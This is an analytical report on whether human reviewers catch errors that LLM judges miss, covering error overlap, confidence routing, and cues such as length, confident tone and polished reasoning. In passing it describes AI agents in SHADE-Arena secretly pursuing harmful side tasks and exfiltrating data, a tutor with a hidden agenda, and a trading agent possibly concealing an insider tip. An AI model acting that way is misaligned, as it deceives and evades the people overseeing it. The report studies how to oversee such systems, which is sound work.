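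Counting risk as well as opportunity changes the comparison between domains. Shi and colleagues note that tasks about deceptive AI offer a relatively large opportunity. Liar's Bench does, at 14.9% of test items, but its risk is almost as large, at 14.6%. On the 58 test items about bias and fairness, people mostly added risk. They were right on only 37.9% of them, while Sonnet was right on 84.5%.

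SafeAgentBench comes closest to the misses this report is about, because a model that lets a robot carry out a dangerous task has approved something it should have rejected. On tasks that spelled out the objects and actions involved, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet would have allowed, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people would have allowed. People were also too cautious more often, refusing 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused one that people accepted.

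The optimists predict this, because someone who has used a stove knows what can go wrong with one. But against Gemini, people's lead on the unsafe tasks was only 20 to 8. Much of the advantage therefore reflects a weakness of Sonnet's. This dataset also had only 11 unassisted raters.

The human advantage may be easy to remove on CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about different cultures that makes up almost a third of the collection. Each question lists several statements to mark true or false, and in 1,141 of 1,227 questions exactly one is true. When Sonnet marked more than one as true, people won 96 disagreements and Sonnet won 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one, it won 133 and people won 20. Telling Sonnet in the prompt that usually only one statement is true might prevent many of the errors that people corrected.

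### People as a check on an AI fact-checker

In most of Shi and colleagues' tasks, the model answers a question or classifies a situation. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues is closer to what an LLM judge does. They took 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's Gemini models had written to users, and had both people and an AI rater judge whether each sentence was accurate.

The AI rater split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence, quoted what it found and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured the rater's confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. About five or six people, who also had access to the web, rated each sentence.

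The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the human majority on 80.6%, while a single person averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater 60.5%. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the AI verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

People found the same sentences hard. Their accuracy works out to about 82% on the sentences where the AI rater was confident, and 11 points lower where it was unsure. The AI rater's accuracy fell much further, from about 92% to 60.5%. So people can be useful even when their errors overlap with the model's, as long as there is a way to find the items where the model is less accurate than they are.

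Jain and colleagues picked the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which, as they acknowledge, tends to exaggerate it. In a later round, with more practised raters and the same cut-off, the combination reached 90.3%. The gain is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one set of ratings, but the later round used the same sentences, so it doesn't show that the cut-off would work on new ones.

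The reference labels are a more serious problem. They came from what Jain and colleagues call "high quality human raters", who may accept the same false sentences as ordinary raters. When that happens, the ordinary raters get credit for accepting a false sentence, and an AI rater that rejects it is marked wrong.

A small number of such cases could change the result. People were right on about 30 more of the 280 uncertain sentences than the AI rater was. If 15 of the sentences on which people seemed right and the AI rater wrong had incorrect labels, correcting each label would take a point from people and give one to the AI rater, which would erase the lead. Those 15 would be about 5% of the 280 sentences, which are probably among the hardest to label. There is no evidence that the labels were this bad, and labeling mistakes could also have lowered the human score.

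### Are the errors really "non-overlapping"?

Xu and colleagues tested whether the fact-checking result held for other tasks. They drew items from nine existing sources, then dropped one source, a set of trivia questions, because GPT-5-mini got nearly all of them right. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 items to tune their methods and tested on the other 952. The model's answer was its most common answer across 20 attempts, and a human answer was the majority answer from up to three people.

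GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test items and people on 49.9%. On 8.9% of the items, people were right and the model was wrong. The best way of combining the two was right on 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone, or about four answers out of 952. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the gain can't be distinguished from zero.

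They still describe human and AI errors as "systematically non-overlapping across task types" because the disagreements follow patterns. In Hidden Agenda, a set of conversations in which an AI tutor may be pursuing a secret goal, people noticed when the tutor was trying to get someone's email address, while the model detected suspicious links. On factual questions, people did better than the model only when a single search was enough, and the model did better when several facts had to be combined.

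Those patterns describe the items that one side got right, but measuring overlap also requires counting the items that both got wrong. If the errors were independent, people would have been right on 49.9% of the model's errors, or 15.5% of all items. They were actually right on only 29% of the model's errors, or 8.9% of all items. Both sides were wrong on about 22% of items, more than twice as many as people got right and the model got wrong. The errors overlap more than chance would predict, with a phi of about 0.29.

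This comparison works only if the 8.9% and the two accuracy figures cover the same items. The dataset counts are consistent with the 8.9% covering the 952 test items. Six of the eight datasets had between 5 and 14 items each that only people got right. For the 8.9% to cover all 1,586 items, people would have had to be right on nearly every one of the model's errors in the other two datasets, which isn't plausible.

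Part of the overlap between people's and the model's errors comes from pooling very hard questions with easier ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of specialist academic questions, the model got only 19% right and people got 12.5%. Accounting for each dataset's accuracy rates lowers the opportunity expected if their errors were independent from 15.5% to 12.0%. That removes about half of the apparent overlap, but the observed opportunity of 8.9% is still lower than expected.

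The claim that people catch what LLM judges miss best fits SHADE-Arena, where some AI agents secretly carry out a harmful side task. People and the LLM judge disagreed on about 60% of those transcripts, compared with 51% expected if their errors were independent, but with only 64 test transcripts, that difference could be due to chance.

The SHADE-Arena labels add further doubt. Xu and colleagues counted a transcript as deceptive if the agent completed its harmful side task and as honest if it didn't. An agent that tried to steal data and failed would count as honest, and anyone who flagged it would be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues found a transcript in the same dataset where raters seemed to have deferred too readily to the model's verdict of "suspicious", but the agent had in fact exfiltrated data.

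Xu and colleagues acknowledge that many of GPT-5-mini's errors are on items that people also find difficult. A fairer summary is that people and the model share many errors, and the ones they don't share sometimes differ in kind.

### What happens when people see the model's answers

Catching what an LLM judge misses depends on people forming their own judgement. Shi and colleagues showed a separate set of raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. They shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence so that raters would be less tempted to follow its top answer.

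With the candidate answers, people's overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%. But the share of Sonnet's errors that they corrected fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, which reduced the items on which they corrected Sonnet from 12.7% of all items to about 7%. This loss barely shows in overall accuracy because people became more accurate on the items Sonnet got right.

In one Liar's Bench example, a trading agent tells its manager that it received an inside tip and considered it. The official label is "not deceptive" because the message discloses the tip. All three unassisted raters agreed with the label. The other three raters read Sonnet's argument that the agent was trying to hide its real reason for the trade, along with an argument for the opposite view. All three called the report deceptive, but they were less confident on average than the unassisted raters.

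Shi and colleagues can't be sure that the candidate answers caused the whole drop, because their records don't show that they assigned raters at random. Also, on some factual questions, the Sonnet that raters were scoring could search the web but the Sonnet that wrote the candidate answers could not, so the help was worse than it could have been. But the pattern was similar with Gemini and a different kind of help, in which the model split the task into smaller questions and answered most of them in advance. In that test, the share of errors that people corrected fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

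AI help doesn't always have this effect. Jain and colleagues showed people the search results and quotations their fact-checker had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. On sentences the AI rater got right, people scored 79.3% with this help, compared with 71.3% without it. On sentences the AI rater got wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. When people also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unassisted people on the sentences the AI rater got wrong.

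Combining the AI rater with people who saw only its evidence raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. In a later round, when the human raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made their ratings worse. A developer who wants people to catch the AI rater's misses should therefore hide its verdict until those people have given their own.

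### Choosing whom to believe

Sceptics reply that the opportunity is useless if nobody can tell when to believe the person. The usual method is to route by confidence, keeping the model's answer when its confidence is high and taking the human answer when it is low. This worked for fact-checking. Shi and colleagues tried it across their own datasets, with four ways of measuring confidence and several ways of rescaling the scores and choosing between answers.

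They tested 260 combinations and reported the routing rule that did best on the test items for each, which favors the method. Even so, routing scored 0.3 points lower on average than using the better single source for every item. That average includes raters who had seen AI help, and some combinations did better. When routing between Sonnet and unassisted committees, the best rule gained 0.9 points over Sonnet alone on the pooled test items. Oracle selection, which picks whichever source is right on each item, would have gained 12.1 points.

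Confidence is useful for routing only if it is lower on wrong answers than on right ones. Shi and colleagues measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. That chance is 0.5 if the scores are no better than guessing and 1 if right answers always score higher. It was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's.

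Such scores work best when the model's answers vary. If it answers a question five times and gives three different replies, at least two are wrong. But if it misreads the question, it may do so in the same way every time, and its answers will then be as consistent as when it is right. On 39 unsafe SafeAgentBench tasks, Sonnet approved the robot's action in all five attempts, and all three people rejected it. Because both sides were unanimous, the rule treated them as equally confident. It settled ties in favour of the model, so all 39 corrections were lost.

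Xu and colleagues found the same problem in a more extreme form. On their three datasets about deceptive assistants, all 39 ways they tried of calculating GPT-5-mini's confidence scored about 0.5. Rescaling can't fix this. It can lower an overconfident 95% to a more accurate 60%, but right and wrong answers that both started at 95% will both end up at 60%.

Even with a good confidence score, many errors go unreviewed. In the fact-checking study, by our calculation, about 125 of the AI rater's 236 errors, more than half, were on sentences where it was confident. The routing rule was still correct to keep the AI verdicts on all of those sentences, because people were right on about 165 fewer of them than the AI rater was.

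Another approach is to route questions by subject instead of by confidence. Shi and colleagues turned the patterns that Xu and colleagues had noticed, such as people being better at recognizing social manipulation, into instructions for a language model that decided who should answer each question. The results averaged 1.1 points below the model alone. That gap could be chance, but it gives no sign that the patterns carry over to new datasets, as one would expect if they were systematic.

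The optimists' best reply is that routing is the wrong test for a safety check. A router has to choose whose answer to keep, and its accuracy score counts every error equally. A two-stage check needs neither that choice nor a confidence score, because one objection is enough to stop an answer. This makes sense when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. On the SafeAgentBench tasks described earlier, letting people veto Sonnet's approvals would have stopped 48 more unsafe tasks, but it would also have blocked 15 safe ones.

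The reply holds only where people catch wrong answers that the judge accepted. On the Liar's Bench items about insider trading, people corrected 31 of Sonnet's errors and made six that Sonnet avoided. All 31 were false alarms, in which Sonnet had called an honest report deceptive. Among the deceptive reports, people caught none that Sonnet had missed, and they missed four that Sonnet had caught. Letting people veto the reports Sonnet accepted would have added two false alarms and caught no deceptive reports. A developer could use the human advantage on these items only by letting people overrule Sonnet's rejections.

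When misses and false alarms are equally harmful, the developer can send disagreements to an expert. In Shi and colleagues' data, exactly one of the two sources was right on 28.2% of the items. An expert who resolved all of those correctly would raise accuracy to the 78.0% ceiling. That would be expensive, since people would have to rate every item before the expert saw any, and it would not correct the 22.0% that both sources got wrong.

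### What the tasks and models leave open

Much of this evidence comes from answering questions rather than judging answers. Close to half of Shi and colleagues' items ask for facts or the solution to a puzzle, as do about four fifths of the test items in Xu and colleagues' study. When people get such an item right and the model gets it wrong, they have solved a problem that the model couldn't, but they haven't examined a plausible wrong answer and rejected it.

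People might catch more errors as reviewers than these studies suggest, because checking a proposed answer is often easier than coming up with one. They might also catch fewer, because a wrong answer can persuade the person reading it. The drop from 36.7% to 20.6% when raters saw Sonnet's candidates suggests that this happens. Those raters read an argument for more than one answer, whereas someone reviewing a model's reply usually reads an argument for only one.

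Shi and colleagues also chose tasks that models do badly on. They reviewed more than forty benchmarks and kept only those on which a test model scored below 70%. The most common reason for rejecting a benchmark was that models had almost solved it. On a test of spotting hidden backdoors in code, for example, the model was already right 95.8% of the time. Hard tasks suit a study of how people and models differ, because people can't correct a model that makes no errors. But the 12.7% opportunity was measured on these hard tasks, and it would be smaller in ordinary use.

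The models were not the strongest of their time either. GPT-5-mini is a small version of GPT-5, and Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were cheaper than their makers' best models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since. Stronger models make fewer errors, which leaves fewer for people to correct. We don't know whether people would still correct a third of the remaining errors. If newer models stop making the mistakes that people find obvious, that share will fall.

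A strong model can leave people few errors to catch. On the trivia questions that Xu and colleagues dropped, GPT-5-mini got 177 of the 180 test questions right, and people got 147. Even if people had corrected all three of its errors, they would have missed 33 questions that it got right.

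## The case that length, confidence and fluent reasoning sway people and LLM judges alike

Most raters in those studies answered the questions themselves, whereas a reviewer judges a finished answer, and a wrong answer can look just like a right one. Checking an answer properly may mean redoing a calculation or looking up several facts, while deciding whether it sounds well informed takes a few seconds.

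Reviewers who can't do the full check may rely on cues, visible features that usually go with quality. Detailed answers often come from people who know the subject, and people who are unsure often say so. A reviewer who relies on such cues will be right most of the time but will tend to miss wrong answers that are long, confident and well written. If an LLM judge relies on the same cues, it will tend to miss the same answers.

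*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) shows how little time raters have for checking. The researchers asked online raters to look for ten kinds of error in product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. They told raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they paid 60p for each pair of texts, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so raters spent less than three minutes on a typical pair. Raters agreed closely on whether a text refused the request, which is easy to see (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but less on whether it contained a factual error (0.64).

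Another group of raters gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered that score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Although the instructions said to judge the facts regardless of the request, raters also marked texts as less factual when the texts answered the wrong question, apparently because one obvious fault made them suspect others.

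### How a model can learn cues from human choices

An LLM judge could have learned from people to rely on cues such as length, confidence and fluent reasoning. Lack of time doesn't explain why it would rely on them, because it can read a long answer in seconds.

Many developers train a reward model, which scores answers to predict which ones people prefer. It is trained on pairs of answers, with a record of which one a person chose. If the two answers score s₁ and s₂, the model estimates the chance that a person picks the first as 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)). Training adjusts the scores until these estimates fit the recorded choices. Developers then use the reward model to train chatbots, which often also serve as LLM judges.

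Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked at 2,500 of the answer pairs used to train several popular reward models. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, people had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. A reward model whose only input was the formatting would fit these choices best by giving lists a bonus of ln(0.655 / 0.345), or about 0.64. It would then score every list above every answer without one, even though people had preferred the answer without a list 34.5% of the time.

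The example shows how a mild human tendency can become a firm rule in a model, though the effect is weaker in real reward models because their input includes much more than formatting. It also shows how a model can learn a preference that people don't have. People may have chosen many of those lists because the content was better, and the model would still give higher scores for the formatting.

### Confident wording

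The best-known evidence that confidence misleads human raters comes from a second experiment by Hosking and colleagues. They gave five language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Other texts had a normal tone or unusually simple or complex language, for 1,500 texts in all. Online raters marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the texts themselves. These are the results for factual errors, leaving out texts that refused the request:

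| Tone | Texts that raters flagged | Texts in which the researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters flagged the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. Even if every flag was correct, raters caught 9% of the errors in those texts (2.2 / 24.6), compared with 57% in the cautious ones.

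Those ceilings are rough. The researchers had 300 texts, about 60 in each of five styles, so the error rates are based on roughly 14 faulty texts in the assertive group and six in the cautious group. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could see the tone of each text. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The results don't show how many flags were on texts that really had errors, so raters may have objected more to cautious texts whether or not they were right. Still, raters flagged the assertive texts less than a third as often as the cautious ones, with no sign that the assertive texts had fewer errors.

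Two later studies measured people's confidence instead of the errors they missed. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) varied how certain a model's explanation sounded. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation sounded more certain, regardless of the model or type of question. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions alone and then saw a model's answer. In the group that also saw the model's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, but people's average confidence rose twice as much, from 69% to 85%.

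LLM judges react to tone too, but in a different way. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took answers to trivia-style questions and added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure", without changing the answer itself. Each judge also received a correct reference answer. Here is how two of the judges, both open models from Meta, did on answers that GPT-4 had written:

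| | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B: wrong answers accepted | 53% | 38% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B: right answers rejected | 5% | 10% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B: wrong answers accepted | 32% | 26% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B: right answers rejected | 5% | 6% | 8% |

The smaller judge rejected hedged answers far more often, whether they were right or wrong. That matches Hosking and colleagues' raters, who flagged more errors in cautious texts. But both judges accepted fewer wrong answers with confident phrases than plain wrong answers. The larger judge reacted much less to either kind of phrasing, and across the five judges tested, the effect was smaller in larger models. Some hedges were strong enough to pass for a refusal. One answer opened with "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then named a character, and a judge could reasonably have marked it down for that.

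The same paper reports that human judges went by whether the answer was correct and ignored the added phrases. This seems to contradict Hosking and colleagues, but both results make sense if people rely on tone mainly when answers are hard to check. The questions here had short answers and a reference to compare them with, while Hosking and colleagues' raters had to look up facts scattered through a longer text. The LLM judges reacted to tone even when given the correct answer, so the difficulty of checking can't fully explain their behaviour.

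Newer LLM judges may be much less swayed by confident wording. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) rewrote the answers a model was least confident about to sound unsure, then gave them to GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The judges' ability to tell right from wrong usually improved by less than two points, however many answers were rewritten. But the score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. If hedging made the judges reject more of both, the gain on wrong answers would offset the loss on right ones, and the score would hardly change.

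### Length and detail

Both people and models favour longer answers, at least when the extra length adds something. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions. Some answers were about 100 words and others about 50, and some contained deliberate factual or language errors. Then 377 online workers, 20 people with master's degrees, GPT-4 and Claude-1 compared the answers in pairs.

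They turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The gap between two ratings gives an expected win rate, so the ratings show how a long answer would do against a short answer with no errors:

| Long answer | Online workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |
| Several minor factual errors | 59% | 49% | 65% | 68% |
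| Several major factual errors | 58% | 31% | 21% | 40% |

The row for minor errors is the best evidence here that length misleads both people and LLM judges. The online workers and both models preferred a longer answer with about three small mistakes, such as invented names or wrong numbers, to a shorter one with none. The experts were evenly split.

Online workers still preferred the long answer when it contained major errors, some of them glaring. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and a mixture of flute playing and yoga called "Floga". But GPT-4 would pick such an answer over a short correct one only about a fifth of the time. On these answers, the judge would have caught errors that people missed.

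The preference for length is partly reasonable, because Wu and Aji asked the models to consider the level of detail, and a 100-word answer usually has more detail than a shorter one. The models date from 2023, and the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

Another way to test for length bias is to add words without adding information. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, padded one of two answers this way and checked whether six LLM judges changed their verdicts. Depending on the judge, the verdict stayed the same in 88% to 98% of cases, compared with 97% to nearly 100% when the researchers asked again without changing anything. One answer in each pair was clearly better, which probably limited the effect of padding. Ye and colleagues also found that some judges were biased against very long answers, so the direction of the effect varied too.

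### Do models exaggerate what people like?

Bharadwaj and colleagues offer the main reply to the shared-cue argument. They gave people and models the same controlled pairs to test five features: length, list formatting, technical jargon, flattering agreement with the user (sycophancy) and vagueness.

Long answers differ from short ones in more than length, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to rewrite an answer to increase one feature, such as length, without changing anything else. Rewriting can have side effects, such as a smoother style, so they then had GPT-4o shorten the longer version and compared the two rewrites, rather than comparing the longer version with the original. Any such side effects should appear in both rewrites.

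The researchers report skew and miscalibration for each feature. Skew is how often a reviewer prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is how often a model's choice differs from the majority choice of three people on the same pair. People judged 100 pairs per feature. They were paid online raters, except for vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions needed expertise.

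In the pairs that tested length, people preferred the padded version 34% of the time, while four reward models preferred it 60% of the time. In the pairs that tested jargon, people preferred the version with more jargon 21% of the time and the reward models 48%. Across all five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

The average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. On these pairs, people slightly tended to choose the response with less of a feature, while the model tended more strongly to choose the one with more.

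People and reward models leaned in opposite directions on length, so the models did more than exaggerate a human bias. This also helps explain Wu and Aji's results. People seem to like longer answers that tell them more and to dislike padding. A reward model trained on their choices could easily learn to favor length without learning to distinguish useful detail from padding.

The LLM judges Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. Such judges may be more likely than people to accept an answer that agrees with a user's false belief. But that is a guess, because the pairs were about tone and opinion, and nobody labelled the answers as right or wrong.

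Lists are the exception that best supports the view that the same cues sway people and LLM judges. People and reward models preferred lists about equally often, and the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in only about 13% of pairs. Reward models also preferred flattery about as often as people did, or slightly less.

The human judgments behind these figures are noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues count only pairs with a clear winner in their agreement rates, and those rates imply that all three people agreed on only about one length pair in six. In the rest, the "human majority" was two people, with a third who disagreed or called it a tie. A model could conflict with many of these majorities even if its preferences matched a typical person's. Noise also pulls human preferences toward 50%, while a reward model gives the same result every time. The noise could make a human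 preference look weaker than it is, but it couldn't make a preference for padding look like a dislike of it.

### Convincing reasoning

A written justification is a harder case than tone or length because it contains real information. A reviewer can follow the steps and find the one that fails, but the steps can also persuade someone who would have rejected the bare answer.

Zhu and colleagues tested both people and LLM raters on this. They chose 40 model answers to competition-style maths problems, and half of the answers were wrong. Nineteen university students who had passed a screening test each judged eight problems with only the final answer showing and eight others with the model's full working. They had three to four minutes per problem and no calculator or scratch paper.

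The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the working. The difference is about four verdicts in 150 and could easily be chance, so it isn't strong evidence that the working hurt them. Zhu and colleagues don't give the students' accuracy separately for right and wrong answers. The working could have made them miss more wrong answers while helping them confirm right ones, and the overall figure wouldn't show it.

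Shi and colleagues' data give more reason to suspect harm. Raters who had read Sonnet's suggested answers and reasons corrected far fewer of its errors than raters who hadn't.

LLM raters' accuracy rose from 55.0% when they saw only the answer to 84.8% when they saw the working. Half the answers were wrong, so accepting more of them couldn't by itself have produced that gain. But part of the gain comes from how the researchers picked the problems. They chose equal numbers that LLM raters had judged correctly and incorrectly from the answer alone, which all but guaranteed a starting score near 50%. The LLM raters also had to reply at once, while students had minutes to think. When the LLM raters could reason before replying, they scored 85.0% without the working and 90.8% with it, a much smaller gain.

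Zhu and colleagues describe the agreement between students and LLM raters as high, with a kappa of about 0.5 when both saw the working. But this kappa compares verdicts rather than errors, and two accurate reviewers will agree often even if their errors have nothing in common. On a set that is half right and half wrong, if reviewers with accuracies *a* and *b* err independently and accept about half the answers, their kappa should be about (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1). Here is how that compares with what the researchers found:

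| LLM raters | LLM accuracy | Student accuracy | Kappa found | Kappa if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, immediate reply | 55.0% | 83.6% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Answer only, reasoning first | 85.0% | 83.6% | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| With working, immediate reply | 84.8% | 80.9% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| With working, reasoning first | 90.8% | 80.9% | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Students and LLM raters agree almost exactly as often as they would if their errors were independent. The one visible gap is in the third row, where both had read the working and the LLM raters answered without reasoning first. Reading the same working may have led them into some of the same mistakes, but the gap disappears when the LLM raters reason first, and 40 problems are too few to conclude much from it.

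So this study gives little sign that people and LLM raters miss the same wrong answers. Cues should also matter least in this setting. The students had passed a test on this kind of task and their pay depended on getting verdicts right, so they had the ability and a reason to check the maths.

The clearest sign that polish misleads LLM raters comes from another part of the same paper. The researchers took wrong answers to school-level word problems that the LLM raters had accepted when they saw only the final answer, and measured how many the raters caught after reading the working. The raters caught 56% when Llama 3.1 8B wrote the working, but only 38% when another model rewrote it in a more professional style with the same final answer.

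The same thing happened with all three models whose working the researchers rewrote, and with all three styles they tried. The share of errors caught fell by 6 to 19 points each time. But on the harder competition problems, the same rewrites had small and mixed effects. A rewrite could also have made the faulty step less visible, so that raters lost evidence as well as being misled by the style.

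Training a model on preferences may have a similar effect. In one model family, the raters caught 72% of such errors before preference training and 60% after. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made the reasoning behind wrong answers more convincing.

New information did help on factual questions. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the raters caught only 29% to 48% of the wrong answers they had accepted when they saw only the final answer. Having a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones in the text raised those rates by 9 to 22 percentage points. This fits the idea that reviewers lean on how an answer reads when they can't easily check it.

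Invented references can also sway LLM judges. When Ye and colleagues added a made-up source to an answer, the six judges kept their verdict in 66% to 87% of cases, compared with 86% to 93% when nothing changed. ChatGPT was the most easily swayed, while GPT-4 Turbo hardly reacted. The study didn't test people, so it isn't known whether the same sources would have swayed them.

### Same direction, same strength or same misses?

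People and LLM judges could be alike in three ways. A cue such as length or confidence could make both more likely to accept an answer, it could affect both equally strongly, or both could miss the same wrong answers. The third is what matters for a two-stage check, and evidence that a cue sways both in the same direction doesn't establish it.

Suppose half of all wrong answers are polished and half are clumsy. An LLM judge misses 50% of the polished ones and 10% of the clumsy ones, or 30% overall. Each person below also misses 30% overall, and their errors have nothing in common with the judge's except the effect of polish:

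| Person | Misses polished | Misses clumsy | Misses among those the judge missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As swayed by polish as the judge | 50% | 10% | 43% |
| Slightly swayed | 34% | 26% | 33% |
| Not swayed | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Put off by polish | 26% | 34% | 27% |

If polish sways the person only slightly, it barely changes how many of the judge's misses they catch, even though it sways both in the same direction. If polish makes the person distrust an answer, they catch more of the judge's misses than they would if the two made errors independently. Even a cue that makes both reviewers five times as likely to miss a wrong answer raises the share of the judge's misses that the person also misses only from 30% to 43%.

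There is good evidence that some cues sway people and models in the same direction. People and reward models both favor lists, and people and LLM judges both favor longer answers with real detail. Hedging makes some LLM judges less likely to accept an answer, and it seems to have the same effect on people when facts are hard to check. However, people disliked padding, while the reward models preferred it.

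It is much harder to argue that these features sway people and LLM judges equally strongly. Reward models favor jargon more than people do, and LLM judges favor flattery more than people do. In Wu and Aji's study, length had a bigger effect on GPT-4 than on people when neither answer had errors, but GPT-4 was much better at rejecting long answers with major errors. Tone hardly affected the larger judges in the hedging study, so the strength of a bias also depends on which judge a developer uses.

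There is little item-level evidence on whether human raters and LLM judges miss the same wrong answers, and what there is doesn't show much overlap. A model can match people's average preferences without agreeing with them about particular answers. Reward models preferred flattery about as often as people did, but their choices still conflicted with the human majority in about 41% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models to stop favouring long answers, the preference for padding fell by 15 points, but conflicts with people on those pairs fell by only about 3 points, which could be chance.

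Much of the disagreement between people and models in Wu and Aji's figures is probably noise in individual human votes, so the figures are weaker evidence against the shared-cue view than they first appear. Kappa between people and the two models was only 0.09 to 0.14, while the models agreed with each other at 0.51. But the two human groups, online workers and experts, also agreed with each other at only 0.08.

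None of these studies compared the wrong answers that people missed with the ones that LLM judges missed. To test for shared misses directly, researchers could write a plain and a polished version of each wrong answer and have people and an LLM judge review them separately. If polish causes shared misses, both should accept the same wrong answer more often when it is polished, and the increase should be larger than their separate miss rates predict. The test would also need plain and polished versions of correct answers, to show whether polish makes reviewers worse at telling right from wrong or only more lenient.

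## Whether shared misses come from hard items or from thinking alike

A person and an LLM judge can miss the same wrong answers without relying on the same cues, because some errors are harder to spot than others. For example, far fewer reviewers will notice a flaw deep in a long proof than will notice a wrong date for a famous event.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 wrong answers, half of them easy to catch and half hard. An LLM judge and a human rater each miss 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, and their errors are independent within each half.

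| | Wrong answers | Judge misses | Person misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Hard | 500 | 350 | 350 | 245 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 400 | 250 |

Each reviewer misses 40% of the wrong answers overall, but the person misses 250 of the 400 that the judge misses, or 62.5%. Phi is 0.375, almost the same as in Shi and colleagues' data. The overlap is higher than 40% only because both reviewers miss hard answers more often. Hard answers make up 350 of the judge's 400 misses, and the person misses 70% of hard answers whether or not the judge misses them.

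### Same overlap, different remedy

A quarter of the errors get past both reviewers. A developer can use that number alone to decide whether the two-stage check is safe enough, because a wrong answer affects the user the same way regardless of why both reviewers missed it. The reason matters when she tries to improve the check.

Suppose a second developer gets the same totals for another reason. Her 1,000 wrong answers are all equally hard, but the person and the judge share a habit, such as averaging two speeds whenever the distances are equal. Because of this habit, the person gets the same result as the judge on 37.5% of the answers. On the rest, the person misses 40%, independently of the judge. There are again 250 wrong answers that both miss.

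The first developer gains nothing by bringing in a different kind of reviewer who also misses 10% of the easy answers and 70% of the hard ones, because the number of shared misses stays at 250. Giving the human rater more time or training would help. If that cut the rater's misses on hard answers from 70% to 40%, shared misses would fall to 145.

The second developer should look for a reviewer without the habit. A new reviewer who still misses 40% of the wrong answers, but independently of the judge, would reduce the shared misses to 160. If the existing reviewer took more care and eliminated every other mistake, 150 errors would still get through, unless the extra time or training also broke the habit.

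Real cases will involve both hard items and similar thinking, and some remedies address both. A specialist, for example, may find the hard answers easier and also think about them differently. Replacing one language model with another is a weaker remedy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten LLM judges carried only as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. Either hard items or similar thinking could explain these findings.

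### Sorting answers by difficulty

The standard way to separate the two causes is to sort the wrong answers by difficulty and measure the overlap within each group, which is called stratification. In the first example, phi is zero in both halves, so difficulty accounts for all of the overlap. The difference between the halves produces the entire excess joint error of 0.09 (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6), by the same arithmetic as when a study pools wrong and correct answers.

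Real answers don't come labelled easy or hard, and the developer can't use the two reviewers' own verdicts to label them. If she calls an answer hard whenever at least one reviewer missed it, she gets 550 hard answers. Both reviewers missed 250 of these, each alone missed another 150, and the definition excludes any that both caught. Phi in this group is −0.375, so the reviewers appear to make up for each other's weaknesses when they don't.

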